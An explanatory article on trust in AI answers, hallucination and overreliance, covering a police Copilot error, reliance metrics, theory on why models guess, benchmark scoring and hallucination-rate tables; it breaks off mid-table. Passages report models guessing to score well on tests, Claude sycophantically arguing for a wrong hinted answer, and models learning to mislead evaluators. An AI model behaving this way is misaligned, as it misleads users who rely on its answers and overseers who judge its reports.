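# Trust in AI-generated answers: false statements, unreliable sources and how people decide what to rely on

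## What it means to rely on an AI answer

People now ask AI systems many of the questions they once took to a search engine, a reference book or an expert. Most of these systems run on a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An AI answer is the model's reply to a question, whether it appears in a chatbot, a summary at the top of a search page or a report from an AI agent (a model that works through a task over many steps). Some AI answers contain hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that the model presents as fact. Researchers who work on trust in AI study when people accept or reject these answers, and how often they accept correct answers and reject wrong ones.

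In October 2025 West Midlands Police, a force in England, passed on a hallucination as fact. The Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November. On 16 October the Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the city council on sports events, decided on police advice that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets. The ban drew heavy criticism, and the panel met again on 24 October to reconsider it. In a written paper for that meeting, the police described Maccabi's most recent match in the UK as a Europa Conference League group game against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

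The Chief Inspector of Constabulary looked into the paper and reported that one interviewee traced the sentence to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination" (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*). The force's chief constable had meanwhile told Parliament that the match came from "social media scraping". He later told Parliament that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI, which he corrected in writing on 12 January 2026. In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the Home Affairs Committee accepts that he did not mean to mislead anyone, since his own officers had not told him.

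The invented match cannot have caused the ban, because the paper came after the ban. But the committee also saw evidence that some of the force's claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam began as a Copilot query, and some AI-gathered material was already in a letter that the police sent the panel on 10 October. It is hard to say how much this material influenced the decision. The file also contained plenty of human error, such as the figure of 5,000 Dutch officers deployed, which the chief constable later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders gave the inspectors a figure of 1,200. Still, the West Ham sentence is a good example of a convincing false statement. It includes an opponent, a competition, a stage and an exact date, details that normally show somebody has looked something up, though checking a fixture list would have revealed the error in a minute.

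### Trust and reliance

Pilots and plant operators faced this problem with autopilots and control systems long before chatbots existed, so engineers needed terms for it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that researchers on AI advice still build on, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent may be a machine or another person. Reliance is the behaviour of using what the machine provides or leaving it in charge.

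Lee and See based their distinction between trust and reliance on a standard account in social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. The reverse also happens with AI answers, since many people who distrust them use them anyway. A survey of trust is therefore a poor guide to reliance.

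People can rely on automation too much or too little, which the engineering literature calls misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. For AI answers, the usual terms are overreliance, which means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance, which means rejecting a right one.

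People need more than the right amount of trust to rely on a machine well. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, but they add that trust also needs resolution, so that it rises and falls with the machine's capability, and specificity, so that it attaches to a particular function at a particular moment. If a chatbot is right eight times in ten, a person with calibrated trust expects that rate but may still not know which answers are wrong.

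### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

An answer is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it. That makes four outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | appropriate reliance | underreliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | overreliance | appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, adopts a definition that requires a person to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly, so making the right choice by luck does not count.

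Take 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and give them to four imaginary readers.

| Reader | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Accepts 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 32 |
| Accepts 80 after telling most of them apart | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |

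The reader who accepts everything believes every false answer, while the one who rejects everything is never deceived but gains nothing by asking. The last two rows matter more for research on trust because both readers accept 80 answers in 100, yet one makes four times as many mistakes as the other. Both are perfectly calibrated in Lee and See's sense, and both would presumably report about 80% trust if asked, so researchers cannot distinguish them by average trust or the average rate of acceptance.

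The random reader also makes more mistakes than the reader who believes everything, whenever more than half the answers are right. If *p* is the share of answers that are right and *a* is the share a person accepts, someone who cannot tell good answers from bad accepts both at the same rate. They reject right answers at a rate of *p*(1 − *a*) and accept wrong ones at a rate of (1 − *p*)*a*. When *p* is above one half, the sum of the two falls as *a* rises, and it is lowest, at 1 − *p*, when the person accepts everything.

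That conclusion holds only if accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one do equal harm, and they seldom do. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) discusses India's community health workers, who can put patients' questions to a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues, so the patient gets the same care as without the chatbot. A worker who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. If 80 answers in 100 are right, accepting them all means acting on 20 wrong answers, while rejecting them all means missing 80 right ones. So once a wrong answer does more than four times the harm of a missed right one, a worker who cannot tell them apart is better off without the chatbot. If 95 in 100 are right, the break-even ratio is nineteen. This argument assumes a decent fallback. Where the nearest supervisor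 is a day away, rejecting a correct answer does much more harm.

Real people's decisions fit the table less neatly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right on 75% of them. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, each with an explanation.

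| Share of all judgments | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 50.8% | 24.2% | 14.1% | 10.9% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 58.0% | 17.0% | 16.1% | 8.9% |

The second group made more correct judgments, about 67% against 62%, but its members were hardly better at telling good advice from bad. They accepted more of both kinds, taking 77% of the right advice, up from 68%, and 65% of the wrong advice, up from 56%. Both groups would have scored 75% by always agreeing with the model. These results can't be applied directly to chatbots, because each judgment was a choice between two verdicts, so rejecting the advice meant choosing the other verdict. A person who rejects a chatbot's account of a drug interaction still doesn't know what the interaction is.

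The same figures can mislead when they are reported as shares of all judgments. In the first group, people rejected 32% of the right advice and accepted 56% of the wrong advice. Yet underreliance made up 24% of all judgments and overreliance only 14%, because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, which gave people three times as many chances to underrely. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) finds that researchers sometimes report the two rates separately and sometimes combine them into a sum or a ratio, which makes results from different experiments hard to compare.

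Some experiments also record what people thought before they saw the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance as switching away from a right answer after receiving wrong advice. People who keep a wrong answer despite receiving right advice are counted as wrongly relying on themselves. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) used a similar method to study teams that answered questions with the help of two AI systems. Wrong advice misled the teams in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right, and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help.

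This stricter count isolates what the AI changed. It fits everyday use less well, because people mostly ask about things they don't already have an answer to. It also leaves out people who already held a false belief that the AI confirmed. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the police case against Maccabi's fans, but an officer who already thought badly of the fans and then read the same from Copilot would not count as overrelying. For ordinary questions, the plain definition of overreliance as accepting a wrong answer works better.

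### What a reader can judge

People who ask a question don't already know the answer, so they have to judge whether a reply is right by something other than its content. A web page or a human expert usually gives them other evidence to use. Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the agent does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why it exists or, for a person, what their motives are). They also point out that people trust engineers they have never met because engineers are trained and regulated. A reader can ask who wrote something, how often the writer has been right, what the writer wants, and what happens to the writer if they are wrong.

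An AI answer has no author in the ordinary sense. The model writes new sentences, and even when it fetches web pages first, the people who wrote those pages did not write or approve the answer. A link to a page lets readers trace a claim to an author if they open it and the page supports the claim.

Developers and outside testers publish test scores for AI models, often based on thousands of questions. But a score is an average over questions other people chose, and the model behind a product name may have changed since the test. A patient who has seen the same doctor for ten years has more specific evidence of how reliable that doctor is.

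Readers discount a salesman's praise because they know he wants to make a sale. A company that sells AI answers also has a motive, because it wants people to keep using them, but knowing this doesn't help readers tell which sentences are false. An error with no apparent motive, such as a reference to a West Ham match that never happened, is in this respect harder to catch than a lie.

It is unsettled who is accountable when someone relies on a wrong AI answer. In 2025 doctors published the case of a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department with bromide poisoning after seeking diet advice from ChatGPT and then taking sodium bromide for three months. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, when asked about the case, pointed to the company's terms, under which users should not rely on the output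 as a sole source. Such terms leave the risk with the user. However, in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a customer whom its support chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) covers a lawsuit that alleges OpenAI practised medicine without a licence. A doctor who gave the same advice would be accountable to a licensing board regardless of what the courts decided.

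### The word "hallucination"

In computer vision in the 2000s, "hallucinating" a face meant adding plausible detail to a blurred picture, and the word was used approvingly. Its use for false statements spread from machine translation research in the late 2010s and entered the Cambridge Dictionary in 2023, though many researchers dislike it.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that a chatbot's falsehoods are bullshit as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it, speech produced without regard to whether it is true. On their view, a language model cannot be concerned with truth, and its makers designed it to produce text that looks like a statement of fact. They reject the term "lies" because a liar cares about the truth enough to hide it, and "hallucinations" because a person who hallucinates misperceives something. They think the choice of word matters because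 metaphors shape what the public and policymakers expect of a technology.

The term "bullshit" also implies human intent. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt says the bullshitter deceives people about one thing, "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to. It is doubtful that a language model is up to anything in that sense, so the term humanises the software. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", a medical term for patients filling gaps in memory with invented events that they believe. Unlike "hallucination", it doesn't suggest faulty perception, but it still suggests a mind.

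The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects to the term "hallucination" because it treats software as a person and makes plain errors sound like quirks. The second objection matters more for reliance. When the West Midlands interviewee attributed the West Ham match to "an AI hallucination", the phrase explained how the sentence arose in Copilot, but not that officers had copied it into an official paper without checking it.

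## Why language models state false things

A language model produces true and false sentences by the same process, choosing likely words one after another. Developers build it in two stages, and both contribute to false statements. In pretraining, they adjust a network to predict a vast collection of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant using example conversations, people's ratings of its replies and automatic scoring.

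Three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech give the most developed account in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). They argue that pretraining makes some errors almost unavoidable, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. In one example from May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

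### Errors from learning to predict text

Training text contains mistakes, and models repeat some of them. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would make some errors even if its training text had none.

Imagine a list of every plausible text, each one either valid or false, where "I don't know" counts as valid. A base model gives every text a probability, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to false ones. The same model can also serve as a judge of validity, if we accept the texts to which it gives a high enough probability and reject the rest. Kalai and colleagues set this judge an exam. Half the items come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are false texts picked evenly at random. With *V* valid texts and *E* false ones on the list, the judge accepts any text whose probability is above 1/*E*. If it misjudges a share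 *m* of the exam, then

error rate ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*E* − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives the accepted texts and the total the training source gives them.

The judge can wrongly accept a false text. Each false text makes up 1/(2*E*) of the exam, but the model generates an accepted one with a probability above 1/*E*, so each accepted false text adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to *m*. The judge can also reject valid texts because the model gives them too little probability. Suppose these make up a share *q* of the training source, and therefore *q*/2 of the exam. If δ is small, the model also places about *q* of its probability below the cut-off. Valid texts can account for very little of that, since there are at most *V* of them with at most 1/*E* each, so the rest must be on false texts.

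A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know"), so *V*/*E* is 2/364. If the model has no information about the birthday and its training text always gives a date, it may spread its probability evenly over the dates. Each date then gets 1/365, which is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the exam wrong (*m* = 1/2). With δ at zero, the formula puts the error rate at 99.5% or more. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

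What the inequality implies about a model's errors depends heavily on δ. A model that always replies "I don't know" never states anything false, and the inequality still holds because δ is large: the model gives all its probability to a reply that the training text seldom contains. Pretraining discourages a large δ. It penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next, and if the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little probability overall, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the penalty. A well-trained base model should have made that adjustment. This is a weak form of calibration, like that of a weather forecaster whose average forecast matches how often it rains. OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4 fit this idea, showing that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right and that post-training weakened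 the match.

A good model seldom misjudges whether a spelling is valid, because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. Kalai and colleagues treat birthdays as "arbitrary facts", where each question has one right answer, written in only one way and drawn at random, independently of the others. To estimate how many such facts a model lacks, they use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday never appeared. A calibrated base model still gives dates for these people about as often as the training text would, and nearly all of those dates are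 wrong.

The exact result covers *N* training examples, of which a share *s* contain a question that gets an answer exactly once. *E* is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The third term allows for chance, and it matters more than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% appear once. With δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only 7.7% for a million examples and 18.0% for a hundred million. The paper also proves that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20.1% in the larger case, so the 20% figure is nearly exact for collections of that size.

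The theory fits the fact that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear many times in training text. It fits invented references to books and articles less well. Authors and publishers mention their works repeatedly, so few works should appear only once, yet invented references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does, which is plausible but doesn't depend on the titles being rare.

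An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines facts as the statements the training source could produce. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it stated a truth that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by allowing any set of texts to be treated as false, provided the training text contains none of them.

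### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues think that the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *c* of being right therefore earns *c* points on average, while abstaining earns none. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than abstaining.

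Suppose instead that each wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence level that the examiner chooses. The average score for guessing becomes

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *c* is above *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The preprint prints 2 by mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that appeared in *Nature*, give 3.)

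| Chance that the guess is right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, 3-point penalty | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

This is the same break-even arithmetic as for India's community health workers and their chatbot.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, compares two of the company's smaller, now outdated models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short, often obscure factual questions. The scores in the last column subtract one point for each wrong answer.

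| Model (2025) | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points per 100 questions, 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |

The o4-mini model ranks first on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the more cautious model. With the penalty for wrong answers, it falls far behind. Even the more cautious model would have scored higher under the penalty by answering nothing.

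For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues repeated a similar comparison and added a condition in which they told the models that only right answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% of questions to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, enough to pass o4-mini, but its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. For every 100 questions, it attempted about 62 more than before and got about 6 more right. Most of its abstentions had therefore avoided wrong answers, though ordinary scoring had counted them all as failures.

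They also examined ten prominent benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report results, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors might earn 5 or 6.

All this shows what a model would do if it maximised its test score, but not that test scores made real models guess. Scores affect real models through developers, who choose data, training methods and models for release partly by their scores. Nobody outside the companies can observe how much the scores influence those choices.

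In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for the effect of incentives by comparing openly available models before and after post-training. The models answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine, and the predictions were registered in advance. Base models invented references in 4.8% of cases and post-trained models in 56.7%. This rise is what one would expect if post-training rewards answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be steepest where the incentive to invent references was greatest, and it wasn't. Another possible explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that follows an instruction to give references will produce some whether or not it has real ones. Researchers would have to change the reward during training to separate these explanations.

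*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on ordinary questions, rather than references, in which models received partial reward for answering "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers substantially with a modest loss of performance, especially in larger models. This is decent evidence that incentives can change how much a model guesses, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in commercial chatbots comes from leaderboards.

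### Stating the cost of a mistake

Test designers have penalised wrong answers for decades, but usually without stating the penalty in the model's prompt. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" evaluations, which state the scoring rule in the question itself. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams with negative marking. They want existing benchmarks to adopt this approach, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside hundreds of tests that reward guessing.

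In February 2026 they tested the idea on four leading models. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers a question twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. The approximate percentages below are calculated from their published SimpleQA scores for the test in which the question included no scoring rule.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | No answer, with safeguard |
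|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The safeguard removed about 30 wrong answers in 100 from GPT-5, along with about 7 right ones. Most people would call that an improvement, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it because accuracy fell. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty the researchers tried. The result for a penalty of zero deserves less weight than the others because the researchers used a different safeguard there, one that picks the better of the two answers and never abstains.

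Stating the rule helped even without the safeguard. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models guessed less as the penalty rose, but still far too often. When wrong answers lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

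Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users almost never state a penalty for wrong answers. A model could learn to be careful only when a question mentions points, and keep guessing otherwise.

The academic Wei Xing raises a commercial objection in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing accepts the mathematics but thinks that users want confident answers to everything and would leave a chatbot that often declined. Xing adds that working out how confident to be takes extra computing, which companies have reason to avoid. The safeguard above does need more computing, since it generates two answers and compares them, while a normal reply needs only one answer. The prediction about users is less convincing, because SimpleQA is much harder than most of what people ask, so abstention rates on it exaggerate how often a careful chatbot would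 disappoint users. OpenAI also released a model that abstained on half of SimpleQA, despite the commercial risk Xing describes.

### When a familiar name sets off an answer

Research on the inner workings of models gives a more mechanical account of how a guess begins. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They were surprised to find that the model declines to answer by default. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains that one group of internal signals leads the model to decline, and another group, which responds to familiar people and things, switches the first group off. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates the second group, so the model answers.

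Anthropic researchers tested whether the signals a model produces for a familiar name cause it to answer. They asked about Michael Batkin, a person they had made up, and the model declined to answer. When they artificially added the signals, it began to hallucinate, according to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*. The question hadn't changed, so the added signals must have caused the hallucination.

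This can go wrong without any tampering, because a familiar name can stop the model from declining to answer even when it lacks the fact requested. The riskiest questions should therefore be about moderately famous people and things. A model has plenty of facts about very famous people and declines to discuss people it doesn't recognise, but it may recognise a computer scientist from hundreds of papers even if their date of birth never appeared in its training data. DeepSeek's three attempts at Kalai's birthday seem to fit this pattern, although nobody has traced that model's internal signals to check.

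In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in ten small open models from five developers. Just before each model's first word, they measured its strongest tendency to begin an answer and subtracted its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. When they compared an answerable question with an unanswerable one, the difference was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time on average. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

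The cause appeared to be timing and strength. Components that favour answering act in the network's earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the earlier effect. Turning up the abstaining components, even a thousandfold, barely reduced the unsupported answers. A small add-on program that read the activity of both kinds did better, improving the choice between answering and abstaining by 12.2 percentage points over the model's own. These models are far smaller than the ones behind popular chatbots, but the result suggests that many hallucinations occur even though the model has some internal signal to abstain.

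### Agreeing with the user

A model can also say something false because the user already believes it, which researchers call sycophancy. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a test in which researchers gave Claude a hard math problem with an incorrect hint. Claude sometimes produced a plausible argument for the hinted answer instead of following the logic of the problem. A user who gives such a hint sees working that appears to confirm their belief, although the hint produced it.

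Language models probably learn to state false things during post-training. The people who rate a model's replies often can't check them or don't have time to, so a reply that agrees with the rater has an advantage over one that corrects the rater. Naboulsi cites 2024 work by Wen and colleagues, who found that models can learn from human feedback to mislead their evaluators, though nobody set out to teach them that.

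The user's wording triggers a sycophantic error, which can occur even on a question the model would otherwise answer correctly. A guess instead fills a gap in what the model has learned, and it may be wrong however neutrally the user words the question.

### What better models fix

As language models improve, they stop making errors that came from failing to learn a learnable pattern. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Models read text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which works through intermediate steps before answering, spelled out the word and found the single D. Post-training has also reduced the common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that base models pick up from their training text.

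Retrieval, which means fetching documents for the model to read before it answers, prevents many errors about rare facts. For example, a search can easily find a birthday that appeared in only one online obituary, which a model could not be expected to remember. But retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that their argument about scoring also applies to models with search, because ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Some questions have no answer that anyone could find, such as a birthday that no record lists, and others are too ambiguous to have a single answer.

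Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that basic limits guarantee some hallucination and that the way models are graded adds more. Kalai and colleagues argue that a database of known answers with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Both claims are right, but they apply to different systems. A system that answers every question must sometimes be wrong, while one that can decline need not be, though the database in their example would be of little use to most people. The practical question is how much usefulness a model must give up to avoid false statements.

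Greater knowledge does not by itself make a model better at recognising when to abstain. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of the language can simply decline to answer, while one with a little has to judge how reliable that knowledge is. In SimpleQA results from February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 only 37%, yet they gave almost the same share of wrong answers, 28% and 30%. Claude abstained on about half the questions it did not get right, while Gemini abstained on hardly any and gave false answers to the rest.

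## How often AI answers are wrong, and how to read the figures

A language model's hallucination rate depends on the questions, whether the model can search the web, and the total the tester divides by. Published rates for GPT-5, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2025, run from about 1% to 81%. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured one of the five figures below in *HalluHard* and cited two more from earlier tests. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) measured the highest in *AA-Omniscience*. The SimpleQA figure without search comes from the *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues.

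| Test | Web search | What the figure counts | Result for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact: long answers on well-documented topics | No | False claims, out of all claims | about 1% |
| SimpleQA: short, obscure facts | Yes | Questions without a right answer, out of all questions | 5% |
| SimpleQA | No | Wrong answers, out of all questions | 44% |
| HalluHard: specialist questions, answers with references | No | Unsupported claims, or coding answers with invented functions | 65% |
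| AA-Omniscience: specialist facts | No | Wrong answers, out of all answers that are not right | 81% |

The testers used different versions and settings of GPT-5, but that can't account for a range this wide. Search probably explains most of the gap between the two SimpleQA results. The 81% is high in large part because it leaves out the 39% of AA-Omniscience questions that GPT-5 answered correctly. It answered about 49% of all the questions wrong.

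### What AA-Omniscience divides by

Jackson and colleagues built the AA-Omniscience test at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. An AI agent writes the questions from authoritative sources in law, health, software engineering and other fields. The questions are meant to require facts that only an expert would know. One asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as no answer. Another AI model grades the answers.

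Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the shares of all questions that a model gets right, gets partly right, gets wrong and leaves unanswered. Artificial Analysis reports three figures:

accuracy = *c*

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)

hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate measures only what a model does when it fails to give the right answer, so even the most accurate model can have a high rate.

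In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, ranked first on Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, for both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so Fable got 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is those wrong answers as a share of the 21% of questions it failed to get right, which is 12/21, or about 57%. Artificial Analysis publishes whole numbers, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Reading the 57% as the share of Fable's answers that are false overstates that share by a factor of more than four.

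The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable learned the right answers to 1% of the questions, all of them ones it now leaves unanswered, and nothing else changed. Its wrong answers would stay at 12%, but the denominator would shrink from 21% to 20%, so the rate would rise to 60%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium effort setting, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 4%. Versions of Fable 5.2 had the three best net scores, the lowest of which was 64. Carbon's net score cannot have been higher than that, so with a 4% rate its accuracy was at most about 66%. This means Carbon did not give a right answer to at least a third of the questions, but in nearly all those cases it abstained or gave a partly right answer. The table gives figures for Carbon at two possible accuracies, for a small model from 2025 and for an imaginary model that always abstains. The last column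 leaves out partly right answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 65% accurate | 65% | 1.4% | 33.6% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 50% accurate | 50% | 2% | 48% | 4% | 4% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025, earlier questions) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
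| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | none given |

Haiku's rate was less than half of Fable's, yet it gave nearly twice as many wrong answers, and more wrong answers than right ones. A model that never answered anything would get the best possible rate. Some models come fairly close to that. On an earlier version of its leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

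*Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) called Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate" in its headline. On these questions, Carbon gave far fewer wrong answers than Fable, but it also gave fewer right ones. If Carbon is 65% accurate, Fable gets 14 more questions in 100 right and about 11 more wrong. In that case, Carbon is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If Carbon is 50% accurate, the threshold rises to 2.9 times.

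AA-Omniscience differs from ordinary use in two ways that push the figures in opposite directions. The models cannot search, which makes them look worse than a chatbot that can. But the prompt includes an instruction to answer only when confident and a warning that a wrong answer is worse than none, so the models probably guess less than they would in ordinary use.

The questions also change. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000 in the original. The company removed questions that most models could already answer and questions it had published, and corrected others. Most models score lower on the new set even though they haven't got worse, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Still, models have clearly improved. In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero,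 and the best reached 4.8. Thirteen months later, the best score on the harder new set is 67.

### Longer answers with references

HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, tests models in conversations that begin with one of 950 questions about law, academic research, medical guidelines or programming. In each conversation, a second model reads the answer and asks two follow-up questions. The prompts tell the tested model to back its factual claims with references.

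An automated judge then splits the answers into single claims, looks up the reference for each, and reads the full text where it can, including PDF files. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference is false or the source does not support the claim. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, but claimed that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers should not change over time. For programming, where references are rare, the judge looks for invented packages, functions and installation commands, and a single one fails the whole answer.

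The table shows hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search. Newer models have since replaced both.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
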